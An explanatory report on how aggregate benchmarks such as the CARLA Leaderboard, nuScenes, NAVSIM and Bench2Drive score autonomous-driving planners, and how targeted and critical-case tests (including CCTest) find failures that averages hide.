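# Benchmark scores and targeted tests of AI systems: what each finds and misses, with autonomous driving as the main case

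## What do benchmarks and targeted tests each try to find out?

Developers, researchers and regulators judge AI systems by two broad kinds of test. An aggregate benchmark runs every system through the same set of test cases and combines the results into one or a few scores, so that people can compare systems. MMLU does this for language models with exam questions, and the CARLA Leaderboard does it for driving software with routes through simulated towns. A targeted test puts a system into a particular situation, usually because someone suspects a weakness there.

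Benchmarks estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, while targeted tests look for the situations in which it fails. An insurer needs the failure rate, whereas an engineer improving the software needs the list of situations. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two jobs to learning to drive. An instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly, while an examiner follows a set protocol to decide whether the learner passes. Because lessons concentrate on what the learner does badly, the mistakes made in them are a poor guide to how often the same person will have trouble driving to work.

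*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, also separates three problems in testing safety-critical machines in simulation: finding any disturbance that makes a system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

### The parts of a driving test

Suppose a driverless car, which engineers call the ego vehicle when it is under test, comes along a side road to a junction with a main road, where a van with right of way is approaching. The test case is the car's starting position and speed, plus everything the van does from then on. The scenario is what then happens, including the car's response. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms formally. A test case fixes the car's initial state q₀ and the sequence of states s₀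 to sₙ of the objects around it, the car supplies q₁ to qₙ, and the scenario is the two sequences together. The same test case can therefore end in a safe stop with one autopilot and a crash with another.

An oracle is a rule or program that determines whether the car passed the scenario, and the result can depend heavily on what it checks. If the car pulls out and clears the junction half a metre ahead of the van, it passes an oracle that checks only for collisions but fails one that also checks right of way. Other methods don't require a definite violation and instead infer danger from a surrogate safety measure such as time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would meet if neither changed its motion.

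Testers can run the junction in two ways. In open-loop testing, they take a recording of a human driver there, have the planner (the part of the system that decides where the vehicle goes next) produce a path, and compare that path with the recording, but no car follows it. In closed-loop testing, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action affects the situation it faces next. If it creeps too far past the line, it has to respond to the van from that position.

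The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic conditions in which the maker intends the system to work. Exposure is how often a given situation occurs in real use, such as the share of trips on which the car has to yield to a fast van. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that an operational design domain sets out what can happen but not how often. Two testers who agree on the domain can therefore still draw very different sets of cases from it.

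### Normal, critical and accidental cases

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, sort test cases by how hard they press the car:

- Normal cases reflect everyday driving and usually need only a simple response. The van is far off, or the main road is empty.
- Critical cases push the car to its limits but leave it a safe way out. The van arrives at the speed limit when the car is just far enough back to stop.
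- Accidental cases deliberately include abnormal events outside the operational design domain. The van swerves across the junction into the side road, and the tester wants to know how far the car can limit the harm.

Li and colleagues call critical and accidental cases together "adversarial". This report uses the word in a sense closer to that of machine learning. An adversarial test is a case that a search, an optimiser or another agent has shaped to make the system fail. Such a search may find a critical case that a good driver would handle, or a case that nobody could.

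Both passes and failures can mislead. A false acceptance is a pass that does not show competence. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that is close enough to a green light, and moving fast enough, to get through without changing speed. A careful autopilot would pass, but so would one that ignores traffic lights. To tell them apart, the test has to force a change of behaviour, for example by turning the light red while the car still has room to stop.

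A false rejection is a test failure that does not show incompetence. This can happen when another vehicle cuts in so suddenly that the car being tested has no room to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so braking cannot prevent a crash if a truck pulls out 8 metres ahead and blocks the road. Easier cases make lucky passes more likely, but if testers keep making cases harder, they will eventually create some that no driver could pass.

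The evaluation also has to fit the cases. For a broad mixture of cases, Li and colleagues use an overall risk score, which is meaningful only if the mixture represents real traffic. For high-risk cases, they want someone to check in each result whether the car could have avoided the hazard.

### Two cars with the same average

An average score doesn't show where a system fails. Suppose cars A and B both complete 99.95% of their trips without a failure. Car A fails on one trip in 2,000, at random places. Car B fails only at junctions where a parked lorry hides an approaching van until late. It meets such a junction on one trip in 1,000 and fails there half the time.

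| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 10,000 ordinary trips | 5 | 5 |
| Failure rate at the hidden-van junction | 0.05% | 50% |
| Expected failures in 20 tests of that junction | 0.01 | 10 |

No number of ordinary trips will separate the two cars by their averages, because the averages are equal. Twenty runs at the hidden-van junction separate them almost at once. Car A gets through all twenty with a probability of 99%, and car B does so about once in a million attempts. (An engineer who read through the logs of car B's five ordinary failures might also spot the lorry in each of them. The information is in the trips; averaging throws it away.)

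A targeted test alone can't show how often a car fails in ordinary driving. Car B failed in ten of twenty runs, but the tested situation arises on one trip in 1,000, so it leads to failure on 0.05% of trips rather than 50%. Nobody could calculate that rate without knowing how often the situation arises. Car A had no failures at the junction, but that doesn't make it the safer car overall.

Exposure also affects how well an average failure rate applies elsewhere. If both cars move to a town where a lorry hides a van on one trip in fifty, car A still fails on 0.05% of trips. Car B, with the same software as before, fails on 1%, twenty times its previous rate.

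The same thing happens whenever a tester picks the mix of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, which the seller advertises as 90% accurate. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94%. A colleague who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86% and rejects the product. In Germany, which has roughly three dogs to every four cats, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers calculated correctly, and both would have got 90.7% if they had weighted their results by Germany's actual proportions of cats and dogs.

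So a benchmark score gives the failure rate in use only if the benchmark's mix of cases matches that use. Many benchmarks do not aim for this. Zhao considers benchmarks built from deliberately difficult tasks closer to fault-finding than to measuring reliability, although they also report an average. Such a score can still rank systems on the chosen tasks, which is often all the designers wanted.

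### Operational testing and debug testing

Software engineers were debating this question well before there were driverless cars to test. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs with the frequencies expected in real use (the "operational profile") and sees whether failures occur. In debug testing, the tester chooses the inputs that seem most likely to expose a bug. Most of industry trusted debug testing, but advocates of the Cleanroom development method largely dropped it. They relied on formal methods to prevent bugs and on operational testing to catch the rest, and critics replied that this created false confidence.

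Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by how reliable the program is after the testers have fixed everything they found. Earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of exposing a failure.

In their model, a bug is a "failure region", a set of inputs on which the program fails and which a single fix removes. Each region has a failure rate q, the chance that a random input in real use lands in it, and a detection rate d, the chance that a single debug test does. After T tests, the failure probability that a bug still contributes averages q(1 − d)^T under debug testing and q(1 − q)^T under operational testing. With only one bug, debug testing leaves a lower expected failure probability whenever d is larger than q. With many bugs, the contributions add up, so the result depends on which bugs have high detection rates. If debug tests are very good at finding bugs that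 almost never cause failures in use, but poor at finding the one that often does, testers fix bug after bug and the program hardly improves, a situation Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

One of their numerical cases has six bugs. A big one causes a failure once in 100 uses, and five small ones each cause a failure once in 1,000 uses. The debug tester runs one test aimed at each bug, with a 50% chance of finding each small one and a 1% chance of finding the big one. The operational tester runs six random inputs. In this case, the number of bugs found is a poor guide to how reliable the program is afterwards. Debug testing finds at least one bug 97% of the time, against 9% for operational testing, but it is less likely to produce a program that fails at most once in 100 uses (4.1% against 5.8%). Reaching that goal requires fixing either the big bug or all five small ones,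 and operational testing gets six chances at the big bug instead of one. Debug testing still leaves a slightly better program on average, with a failure rate of 1.24% against 1.44%.

Field data suggest that bugs do differ this much in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams studied large IBM software products in the 1980s and found many faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao puts their share at about a third of all faults, though Zhao and colleagues had earlier written over 60%. With either figure, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one that causes a failure every five years.

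In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) report that in two releases of a large commercial system, nearly all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. They suggest that these modules may simply have had the most thorough testing, though they had no data on testing effort to check this.

Frankl and colleagues caution that operational testing is not the better method in general. Debug testing works better when the tester has sound intuitions about where the frequent bugs are, or when the dangerous inputs form a group that ordinary use seldom reaches. If a program already fails extremely rarely, operational tests will almost never hit a bug, so only debug testing has some hope of improving it further, though it cannot show how reliable the improved program is.

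Two assumptions in the 1998 model need care when applied to AI drivers. The model ranks bugs only by how often they cause failures, so a frequent, harmless hesitation at a roundabout outranks a rare failure to see a pedestrian. Frankl and colleagues note that one could apply the analysis separately to each level of severity, which would be necessary for cars. The model also assumes that each fix removes its bug without creating new ones. Wiesbrock points out that engineers cannot repair a neural network by finding the place in the code where a decision went wrong. They usually retrain the network, which may change its behaviour elsewhere too. This weakens the 1998 argument about repair more than the one about measurement.

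Zhao and colleagues apply the comparison to driving. Driving many miles resembles operational testing, because situations come up at their natural frequency, and testing chosen scenarios resembles debug testing. In a simplified version of the 1998 model, with one bug confined to one type of scenario, which method removes the bug more reliably depends on how often each method tests that type. Suppose a tester divides driving into 50 types and gives each 2% of the tests. If the bug is in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, scenario testing gives it twenty times as many tries as mileage does. If the bug is in following the car ahead, and that makes up 40% of driving, mileage gives it twenty times as many tries as scenario testing.

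Some researchers have tried to combine the benefits of both. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a search that follows the gradient of the model's loss, the direction in which its error grows fastest, but favours inputs likely to occur in use. When nobody knows in enough detail how often different inputs occur, the search uses a measure of how natural an input looks instead.

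## How does a driving benchmark turn behaviour into one score?

A drive across a simulated town produces thousands of positions and speeds, and sometimes collisions. To rank driving systems, a benchmark's designers must reduce all of this to one number, which means deciding how much good driving makes up for running a red light. The CARLA Leaderboard multiplies penalties over a whole route. nuScenes measures how far the system's path is from a human driver's, and NAVSIM scores four-second plans for safety, progress and comfort.

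### The CARLA Leaderboard

CARLA is a driving simulator that gives a driving system simulated camera images and laser scans. Li and colleagues describe version 1.0 of CARLA's leaderboard in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. The system drives a car along a set route through a town, among 100 to 200 other vehicles that start at random places and take random turns. At certain points on the route, the simulator also stages one of ten types of incident. For example, the car ahead may brake hard before a junction, or a pedestrian may cross the road.

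The score for a route is R × P. R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and each incident multiplies it by a penalty factor:

| Incident | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that drives faultlessly for 42% of the route and then stops for good also scores 42. The score doesn't distinguish the dangerous car from the useless one, though they would need quite different repairs.

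The factors also produce some odd rankings. A car that completes the route but runs two red lights scores 49, slightly less than the 50 it would get for hitting one pedestrian. A car that has driven 70% of the route without a fault would score 70 if it parked there, but 60 if it finished the route and hit one vehicle on the way. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says that the heavy penalties encourage over-cautious driving.

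### Why Bench2Drive uses short routes

Because the penalties multiply, a few chance events can greatly change the score on a long route. Jia and colleagues give the example of three runs that each complete 90% of a route. The run with no red-light violations scores 90, the run with one scores 63, and the run with two scores 44.1. The problem became worse in version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, where routes are 7 to 10 km long and full of difficult incidents. In mid-2024, every entry there scored less than 10 out of 100.

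Long routes push scores together near zero. Suppose a car always completes its route but makes random errors, on average one per kilometre, and each multiplies its score by 0.70, the factor for running a red light. If the errors follow a Poisson distribution, the expected score on a route of L kilometres is 100 × e^(−0.3L). Over 10 km, that is 5, and a car that makes twice as many errors gets 0.2. Over 150 metres, the two cars would score about 96 and 91, and the average over many such routes is fairly steady.

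Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each containing one situation, such as a cut-in or a parked obstacle. It covers 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each in different towns and weather. The benchmark keeps CARLA's driving score and adds a success rate, the share of routes the car completes in time without any infraction. It also reports success separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

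In the first published results, the additional figures showed differences between two planners with almost the same driving score. VAD scored 39.4 and ThinkTwice 39.9, but VAD succeeded on 10% of the routes and ThinkTwice on 28%. They were equally good at overtaking (17.5% each), while ThinkTwice did about twice as well at merging, emergency braking and traffic signs. On the more recent *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, VAD has a driving score of 42 and ThinkTwice 62, so scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable.

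### nuScenes and the planner that could not see

nuScenes is a collection of 1,000 recorded drives. Its makers intended it for perception tasks such as detecting objects, but researchers began to use it for planning as well. The planner receives the sensor data up to some moment and predicts where the car will be over the next few seconds. The displacement error, or L2 error, is the average distance in metres between the predicted positions and those of the human driver. This is an open-loop test.

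The error is the distance between the plan and the human's path, regardless of what lies between them. If a plan runs 0.4 metres to the right of the human's path all the way, the error is 0.4 metres, whether there is empty road on that side or a cyclist. A plan that passes a parked van a little later than the human did may be safe and still have an error larger than 0.4 metres.

A more basic problem with the recordings was that about 75% of the nuScenes scenes involve little more than driving straight on, according to the review of earlier benchmarks in *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024). In such scenes the car's recent motion nearly determines its next few positions. In 2023 researchers showed that AD-MLP, a small neural network that receives the car's past motion but no camera or laser data, could match the best displacement errors of the time. Many other planners were also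 helped by a left, right or straight command, which their developers had derived from the end of the human's recorded path.

Later experiments measured the difference between predicting a path and driving. Jia and colleagues trained AD-MLP on Bench2Drive data, in which turns and obstacles are common. Its displacement error rose to 3.64 metres, and it completed none of the 220 routes. Even among planners that use cameras, a smaller error did not mean better driving. UniAD-Base had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and succeeded on 9.5% of the routes, while DriveAdapter had an error of 1.01 metres and succeeded on 30.7%.

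Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planners in the closed-loop simulator nuPlan and found almost no correlation between displacement error and the closed-loop score. Researchers still publish displacement error on nuScenes, usually alongside other scores. For example, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, report 0.40 metres for their planner FastWorld.

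### NAVSIM

NAVSIM also uses real recordings, but it evaluates the plan by simulating it. The planner receives camera images, the car's speed and a direction command, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model then follows this path on a map, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does. The planner cannot correct the path along the way. *S2Planner* (2026) therefore treats the result as a measure of one plan in a fixed future rather than of driving over a longer stretch.

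Many scenes in the unfiltered recordings were so easy that a dummy driver that keeps its speed and heading scored 79% overall, against 91% for the human drivers. Dauner and colleagues therefore removed every scene in which the dummy scored above 80%. They also removed every scene in which the human scored below 80%, because such a low score often meant that the annotations were wrong. In the remaining scenes, the dummy scored 22% and the humans 95%. The test set, navtest, has about 12,000 scenes. Because of this selection, a NAVSIM score does not estimate how a planner would do in everyday traffic.

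The score for a scene is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely cover.
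- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever gets within a set number of seconds of a crash, and otherwise 1.
- C is comfort, which depends on limits for acceleration and jerk.

Suppose a car covers 80% of the reference distance in a left turn, keeps its distance from other vehicles and drives smoothly. It scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92%. If it passes too close to another vehicle, it loses the five points for time to collision and scores 50%. If a corner of the car crosses the kerb, the whole turn scores 0. A car that never moves off at a green light can still score 7/12, or 58%, because standing still is comfortable and rarely causes a crash.

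The benchmark calculates a score for each scene, then averages the scores. *S2Planner* warns against applying the formula to the published column averages instead. For DiffusionDrive, a planner from 2025, the averages listed in *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) would give 85.4, while its actual PDMS is 88.1. The averages give a lower result because failures tend to occur in the same scenes. A plan that leaves the road often makes poor progress as well, and multiplying the averages penalises it for both.

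### EPDMS and the second stage

NAVSIM's second version has an extended score, EPDMS, with more components:

| Component | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplies | multiplies |
| Drivable area | multiplies | multiplies |
| Driving direction | – | multiplies |
| Traffic lights | – | multiplies |
| Progress | 5/12 of average | 5/16 of average |
| Time to collision | 5/12 of average | 5/16 of average |
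| Comfort of the plan | 2/12 of average | – |
| Comfort, given the car's earlier motion | – | 2/16 of average |
| Comfort between successive plans | – | 2/16 of average |
| Lane keeping | – | 2/16 of average |

Some of the new components allow for small lapses. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the driving-direction factor is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres on the wrong side, 0.5 between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that.

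Cao and colleagues also introduced a filter that cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for instance by crossing the centre line to get round a parked lorry. *AutoDrive-P3* (2026) reports that the human drivers score 90.3 without the filter and 94.5 with it. Cao and colleagues admit that the filter can hide real failures, since people do not always drive safely.

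The bigger change is a second stage, which tests whether a planner can recover from being slightly out of place. Before the test, a computer reconstructs each scene in 3D from the recorded images and draws what the cameras would have seen from about twelve other positions. These lie up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at 5-metre steps ahead and behind. The planner produces a plan from the real images, then one from each artificial view, and every plan gets an EPDMS.

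The second-stage score is a weighted average across views, and the views that start closest to where the planner's first plan ended count most. If that plan ended at x̂ and view i starts at xᵢ, the view's weight is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score for the scene is the first-stage score times the second-stage score, so a planner that gets 0.9 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54 overall.

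Cao and colleagues tested whether the artificial images in the second stage lower planners' scores, using LTF, a planner trained only on real images. LTF scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images and 61.0 on artificial copies of the same views, so the rendering lowered its score by about a point. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions, so most of the loss came from being in an unfamiliar place on the road.

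The official two-stage test, navhard, has 450 real starting scenes and 5,462 artificial ones. Many researchers, however, publish an EPDMS for the old navtest scenes without the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. *CodeWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an EPDMS of 92.1 for its planner on navtest but 50.6 on navhard.

### What these scores pick up well

A large fixed test set is one of the best ways to find frequent errors and to catch regressions between two versions of the software. A fault that affects 1% of scenes appears in about 120 of the 12,146 scenes in navtest. If a new version raises the rate to 1.5%, about 60 more scenes will fail, far more than chance would explain. Because the scenes are the same every time, developers can also see exactly which ones got worse.

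The scores also separate planners that can drive from those that cannot, at least since benchmark designers dealt with the shortcut in nuScenes. On NAVSIM, Sural and Rajkumar list a score of 65.6 for a network given only the car's own motion and command, while planners that use cameras generally score above 80. AD-MLP is last on the Bench2Drive leaderboard with 18.

Perhaps the greatest benefit of a shared benchmark is that it compares planners on equal terms. Before NAVSIM, one group of researchers tested planners in CARLA and another used nuScenes, and nobody had compared the two groups' planners directly. Dauner and colleagues ran both kinds on the same scenes. TransFuser, a fairly simple planner from the CARLA group, matched UniAD, which needs far more computing power to train. The exact weights hardly affected the top of the ranking in the 2024 NAVSIM competition, which had 463 entries.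 The first three places stayed the same when the organisers weighted the averaged components equally. Bench2Drive also supplies a common training set, so a planner cannot win merely because its developers collected more data.

There is some evidence that the newer scores rank planners much as closed-loop simulation does. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a reduced form of the two-stage EPDMS had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 when only one stage was used. The EPDMS and the closed-loop score both come from simulation, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well the EPDMS predicts driving on real roads.

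### What they lose

The most obvious information lost in the score is how severe each failure was. On NAVSIM, a planner gets 0 for a scene whether it drives into a pedestrian or puts one wheel over a kerb. The benchmark then averages these zeros with the scores from thousands of other scenes, so each one barely changes the result. DiffusionDrive's overall score (PDMS) of 88.1 includes 653 scenes scored 0, about one in nineteen. Sural and Rajkumar modified the planner and reduced this number to 340, which raised the PDMS by only 2.2 points, to 90.3. Another planner could gain about as much by increasing its progress by five or six percentage points in every scene, without avoiding any more collisions.

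The average doesn't show why a planner fails. The component scores help a little, since they record that the car left the drivable area in 448 of DiffusionDrive's 653 zero-score scenes. But to explain the collisions, Sural and Rajkumar had to look at the planner's design. They point out that it estimates where other road users are now but doesn't predict where they will go.

CARLA's score also does not account for who caused a collision. Five of its ten types of staged incident involve something abnormal, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or cars crossing as if they had run a red light. If the ego vehicle collides in one of these, its score falls by the same factor as if it had caused the crash. Li and colleagues object that nobody checks whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision. NAVSIM excludes some collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, such as those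 that happen while it is standing still.

Rare situations may be missing from the test. A random sample of 12,146 scenes has a 30% chance of not containing a situation that comes up once in every 10,000. If the situation does appear, it can move the average by about a hundredth of a point. Making the test set harder helps only with the kinds of difficulty the designers thought of. Waymo has built a separate dataset of situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

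### Passing by luck

A high score can also include passes that the car did nothing to earn. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues work through the case of a car that joins a main road while another vehicle approaches on it. Both drive at constant speed. A collision is possible only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time. If the ego vehicle starts x_e metres from that point at speed v_e, it is inside this zone from (x_e − d)/v_e until (x_e + d)/v_e, and the same formula holds for the other vehicle, with x_a and v_a. The two periods overlap when

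|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a.

At equal speeds, the condition becomes |x_e − x_a| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 metres, a car that never looks or brakes still merges without a collision whenever the two distances differ by more than 10 metres.

If a benchmark picks the difference at random between 0 and 100 metres, this car passes 90% of its merges and has a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. A careful car would pass all of them, so over enough merges the two cars would have different average scores, but the careless one would still appear to have mastered nine merges out of ten.

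Something similar can happen in CARLA. One of its ten incident types is a junction without traffic lights. The software places no particular vehicle there, so whether the ego vehicle has to give way depends on where the random traffic happens to be. Li and colleagues therefore put little weight on how far a car has driven without an incident, and would rather know how many conflicts it met and how each one ended.

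### How close the leaders are

By late 2026, the best planners score almost as high on the first version of NAVSIM as the human drivers, who score 94.8. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the planner DrivoR reaches 94.6 with extra simulated training data. Drive-JEPA scores 93.7, Chen and colleagues' CodeWAM 93.6, and FastWorld 92.2. Ten of the fifteen planners in the table published with FastWorld in November score between 88 and 91.3. A planner would gain 0.1 points, the gap between Drive-JEPA and CodeWAM, by going from zero to full marks in 12 of the 12,146 scenes.

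A planner can score close to the human drivers while driving differently from them. The human drivers have perfect marks for collisions, staying in the drivable area and time to collision, partly because the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which the humans did badly. They lose points almost entirely on progress, averaging 87.5%. CodeWAM averages 90.2% on progress but leaves the drivable area in about 110 scenes. Its extra progress offsets some of the points it loses there. Planners with scores in this range have failed simple turns in targeted tests.

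| Test | Leading scores | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1, navtest | 94.6, 93.7, 93.6 (human 94.8) | to November 2026 |
| NAVSIM v2, navhard | 56.6, 54.5, 53.2 | March 2026 |
| Bench2Drive | 89.1, 86.9, 86.8, 86.3, 85.9 | June 2026 |

The top scores on navhard are close together but far below 100. In March, first place went to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all other road users instead of camera images. The best planner that used camera images was DrivoR, which scored 54.5. OpenDriveLab, a research group that helps run the benchmark, lists the winner of one of the 2025 competitions at 53.06. CodeWAM's score in November was in the same range, at 50.6.

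AlignDrive clearly led Bench2Drive in June, and the next four planners were within one point of each other. Each of the 220 routes is worth at most 0.45 points, so the second-placed planner would drop to fifth if its scores on three routes fell from full marks to zero.

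## How are critical and adversarial driving tests made?

Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so testers have to construct them. They can take them from crash records, calculate them from how quickly the car brakes and accelerates, or have a computer search for them. These approaches require different knowledge of the car and can find different failures.

### Situations from crash records

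The US road safety agency, NHTSA, sorts crashes into 37 types according to what happened just before them, such as a car in front braking or a left turn across oncoming traffic. The ten staged incidents on the CARLA Leaderboard come from this list. Li and colleagues read the leaderboard's code to see what happens in each one. In one, a car appears 25 metres ahead of the car being tested, drives at 36 km/h until it is 20 metres from the next junction, and then brakes as hard as it can. In another, a bicycle waits at the roadside until the tested car comes within 13 metres plus the sideways distance between them, then crosses at 36 km/h.

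A crash type only names a situation, so testers still have to choose the speeds and distances. CARLA uses the same speeds and distances however fast the ego vehicle is going. In a typical layout, a pedestrian steps out 13.5 metres ahead of the vehicle. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 4 metres to stop from 18 km/h and 19 metres from 50 km/h. The same crash type is therefore an easy test for a slow autopilot and a very hard one for a fast autopilot.

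Other researchers vary the entries more. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) places each of eight NHTSA situations on ten routes and creates ten versions per route, which makes 800 tests. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds its list from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving. Another vehicle can be in any of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It can hold its speed, accelerate or brake while it keeps its lane, cuts in or pulls out. That gives 72 combinations, and the list keeps the 32 that might cause a conflict. A list built this way can include situations in which nobody has yet crashed.

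Testers can use a catalogue without knowing anything about the driving software, and once they have programmed the situations, they can reuse them for every system. But they need suitable roads. The ten maps that come with CARLA contain only two roundabouts, as Li and colleagues point out, so randomly chosen routes will seldom include one.

A more serious gap is that crash records mostly describe what goes wrong for human drivers, so testers can't rely on them for ideas about mistakes that only software makes. Kim and colleagues tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall at the line, which it removes when the car may go. In one failure, Apollo replanned its route just after the front of the car had crossed the line. It no longer classed the situation as a stop sign, so it never removed the wall, and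 the car stayed there.

### Calculating the hardest case a car can handle

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out a method they later named critical configuration testing, or CCTest. Instead of asking how people have crashed, they work out which positions and speeds leave a car only just enough room. Three functions describe what the car can do:

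- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a standstill.
- AT(v, x) is the time it takes to cover x metres while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of those x metres.

To measure B, testers drive the car towards an obstacle and repeat the run with the obstacle farther away each time, until the car stops without hitting it. To measure AV and AT, they let the car accelerate on an empty road. For a car with constant acceleration a and constant braking b, B(v) = v²/2b, AV(v, x) = √(v² + 2ax), and AT(v, x) = (AV(v, x) − v)/a.

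Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a yield sign at speed v_e and is x_e metres from the area where its path meets the main road. It must then drive another c metres to cross and clear the main road. A vehicle with right of way is x_a metres from the same area, and another vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's path, x_f metres beyond the area. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle with right of way drives at the speed limit V throughout and the stopped vehicle never moves.

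| What the ego vehicle does | When it is safe |
|---|---|
| Stops at the yield sign | B(v_e) ≤ x_e |
| Crosses the main road | V · AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ x_a and B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f |
| Merges onto the main road | V · AT(v_e, x_e) + B(V) ≤ x_a and B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f |

Merging needs a larger gap than crossing because the other vehicle ends up behind the ego vehicle on the same road and must have room to brake. This room adds B(V) to the required gap.

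A car that starts from rest 5 metres before a crossing 20 metres wide and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared covers the 25 metres in 5 seconds and leaves the crossing at 10 m/s. If cross traffic travels at 10 m/s, it covers 50 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 50 metres. If the car instead reaches a merge point after 25 metres, and braking from 10 m/s takes 10 metres, it needs a gap of 60 metres. In both cases, the road ahead must be free for at least 10 metres beyond the junction. If the car is already rolling at 5 m/s when it is 5 metres from the crossing, it gets across in 3.1 seconds and needs a gap of only 31 metres. It could also still stop before the crossing, since braking from 5 m/s takes 2.5 metres.

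At traffic lights, signal timing sets the limit. In CARLA, yellow lasts 3 seconds, and then all directions stay red for another 2. A car that goes when the light turns yellow must enter the junction within 3 seconds and leave it within 5. The stationary car in the example would enter after 2.2 seconds and leave after exactly 5.

The same reasoning gives the limits for real software such as InterFuser, a neural-network autopilot that Li and colleagues tested in CARLA. At 4 m/s, InterFuser takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 13.5 metres of a lane change. In that time, a car driving at 5 m/s in the other lane covers 16.9 metres, and it needs another 2.3 metres to brake. The smallest safe gap is therefore 19.2 metres.

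### Which of two cases is harder?

CCTest counts one test case as harder, or more critical, than another if a safe way through the first guarantees a safe way through the second. All else equal, a 50-metre gap is more critical than a 60-metre gap, because a car that can cross in front of the nearer vehicle could also cross in front of the farther one. The order is only partial, so some cases cannot be ranked. For example, a 50-metre gap with 40 metres of free road beyond the junction is neither more nor less critical than a 55-metre gap with 12 metres of free road.

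The most useful cases are the most critical ones that still have a solution. Li and colleagues place tests on both sides of that boundary. For InterFuser starting from rest at a yield sign, the calculated gap is 24 metres, below which the car should wait and above which it may go. They tried eleven gaps from 0 to 40 metres, each with fifteen distances to the stationary vehicle ahead. They ran every combination five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation, for a total of 825 short runs at one junction and one starting speed. The test generator then examines in more detail the intervals in which the car switches from waiting to going, since a misjudged gap is most likely to show there.

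Other researchers rank cases by traffic density, by the share of simulated futures that end safely, or by how much road the surrounding traffic leaves free. Li and colleagues note that density is a poor guide because dense traffic moves slowly. Estimating the share of safe futures requires sampling many futures, which takes a lot of computation over long periods. CCTest avoids this computation by considering only a few vehicles whose behaviour is fixed in advance.

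Testers can use CCTest without seeing the driving software's code. They need measurements of how the software brakes and accelerates, and someone has to derive the conditions for each kind of conflict. An autopilot that brakes weakly gets an easier test, because the test is based on its measured braking rather than on how hard the brakes could stop the car.

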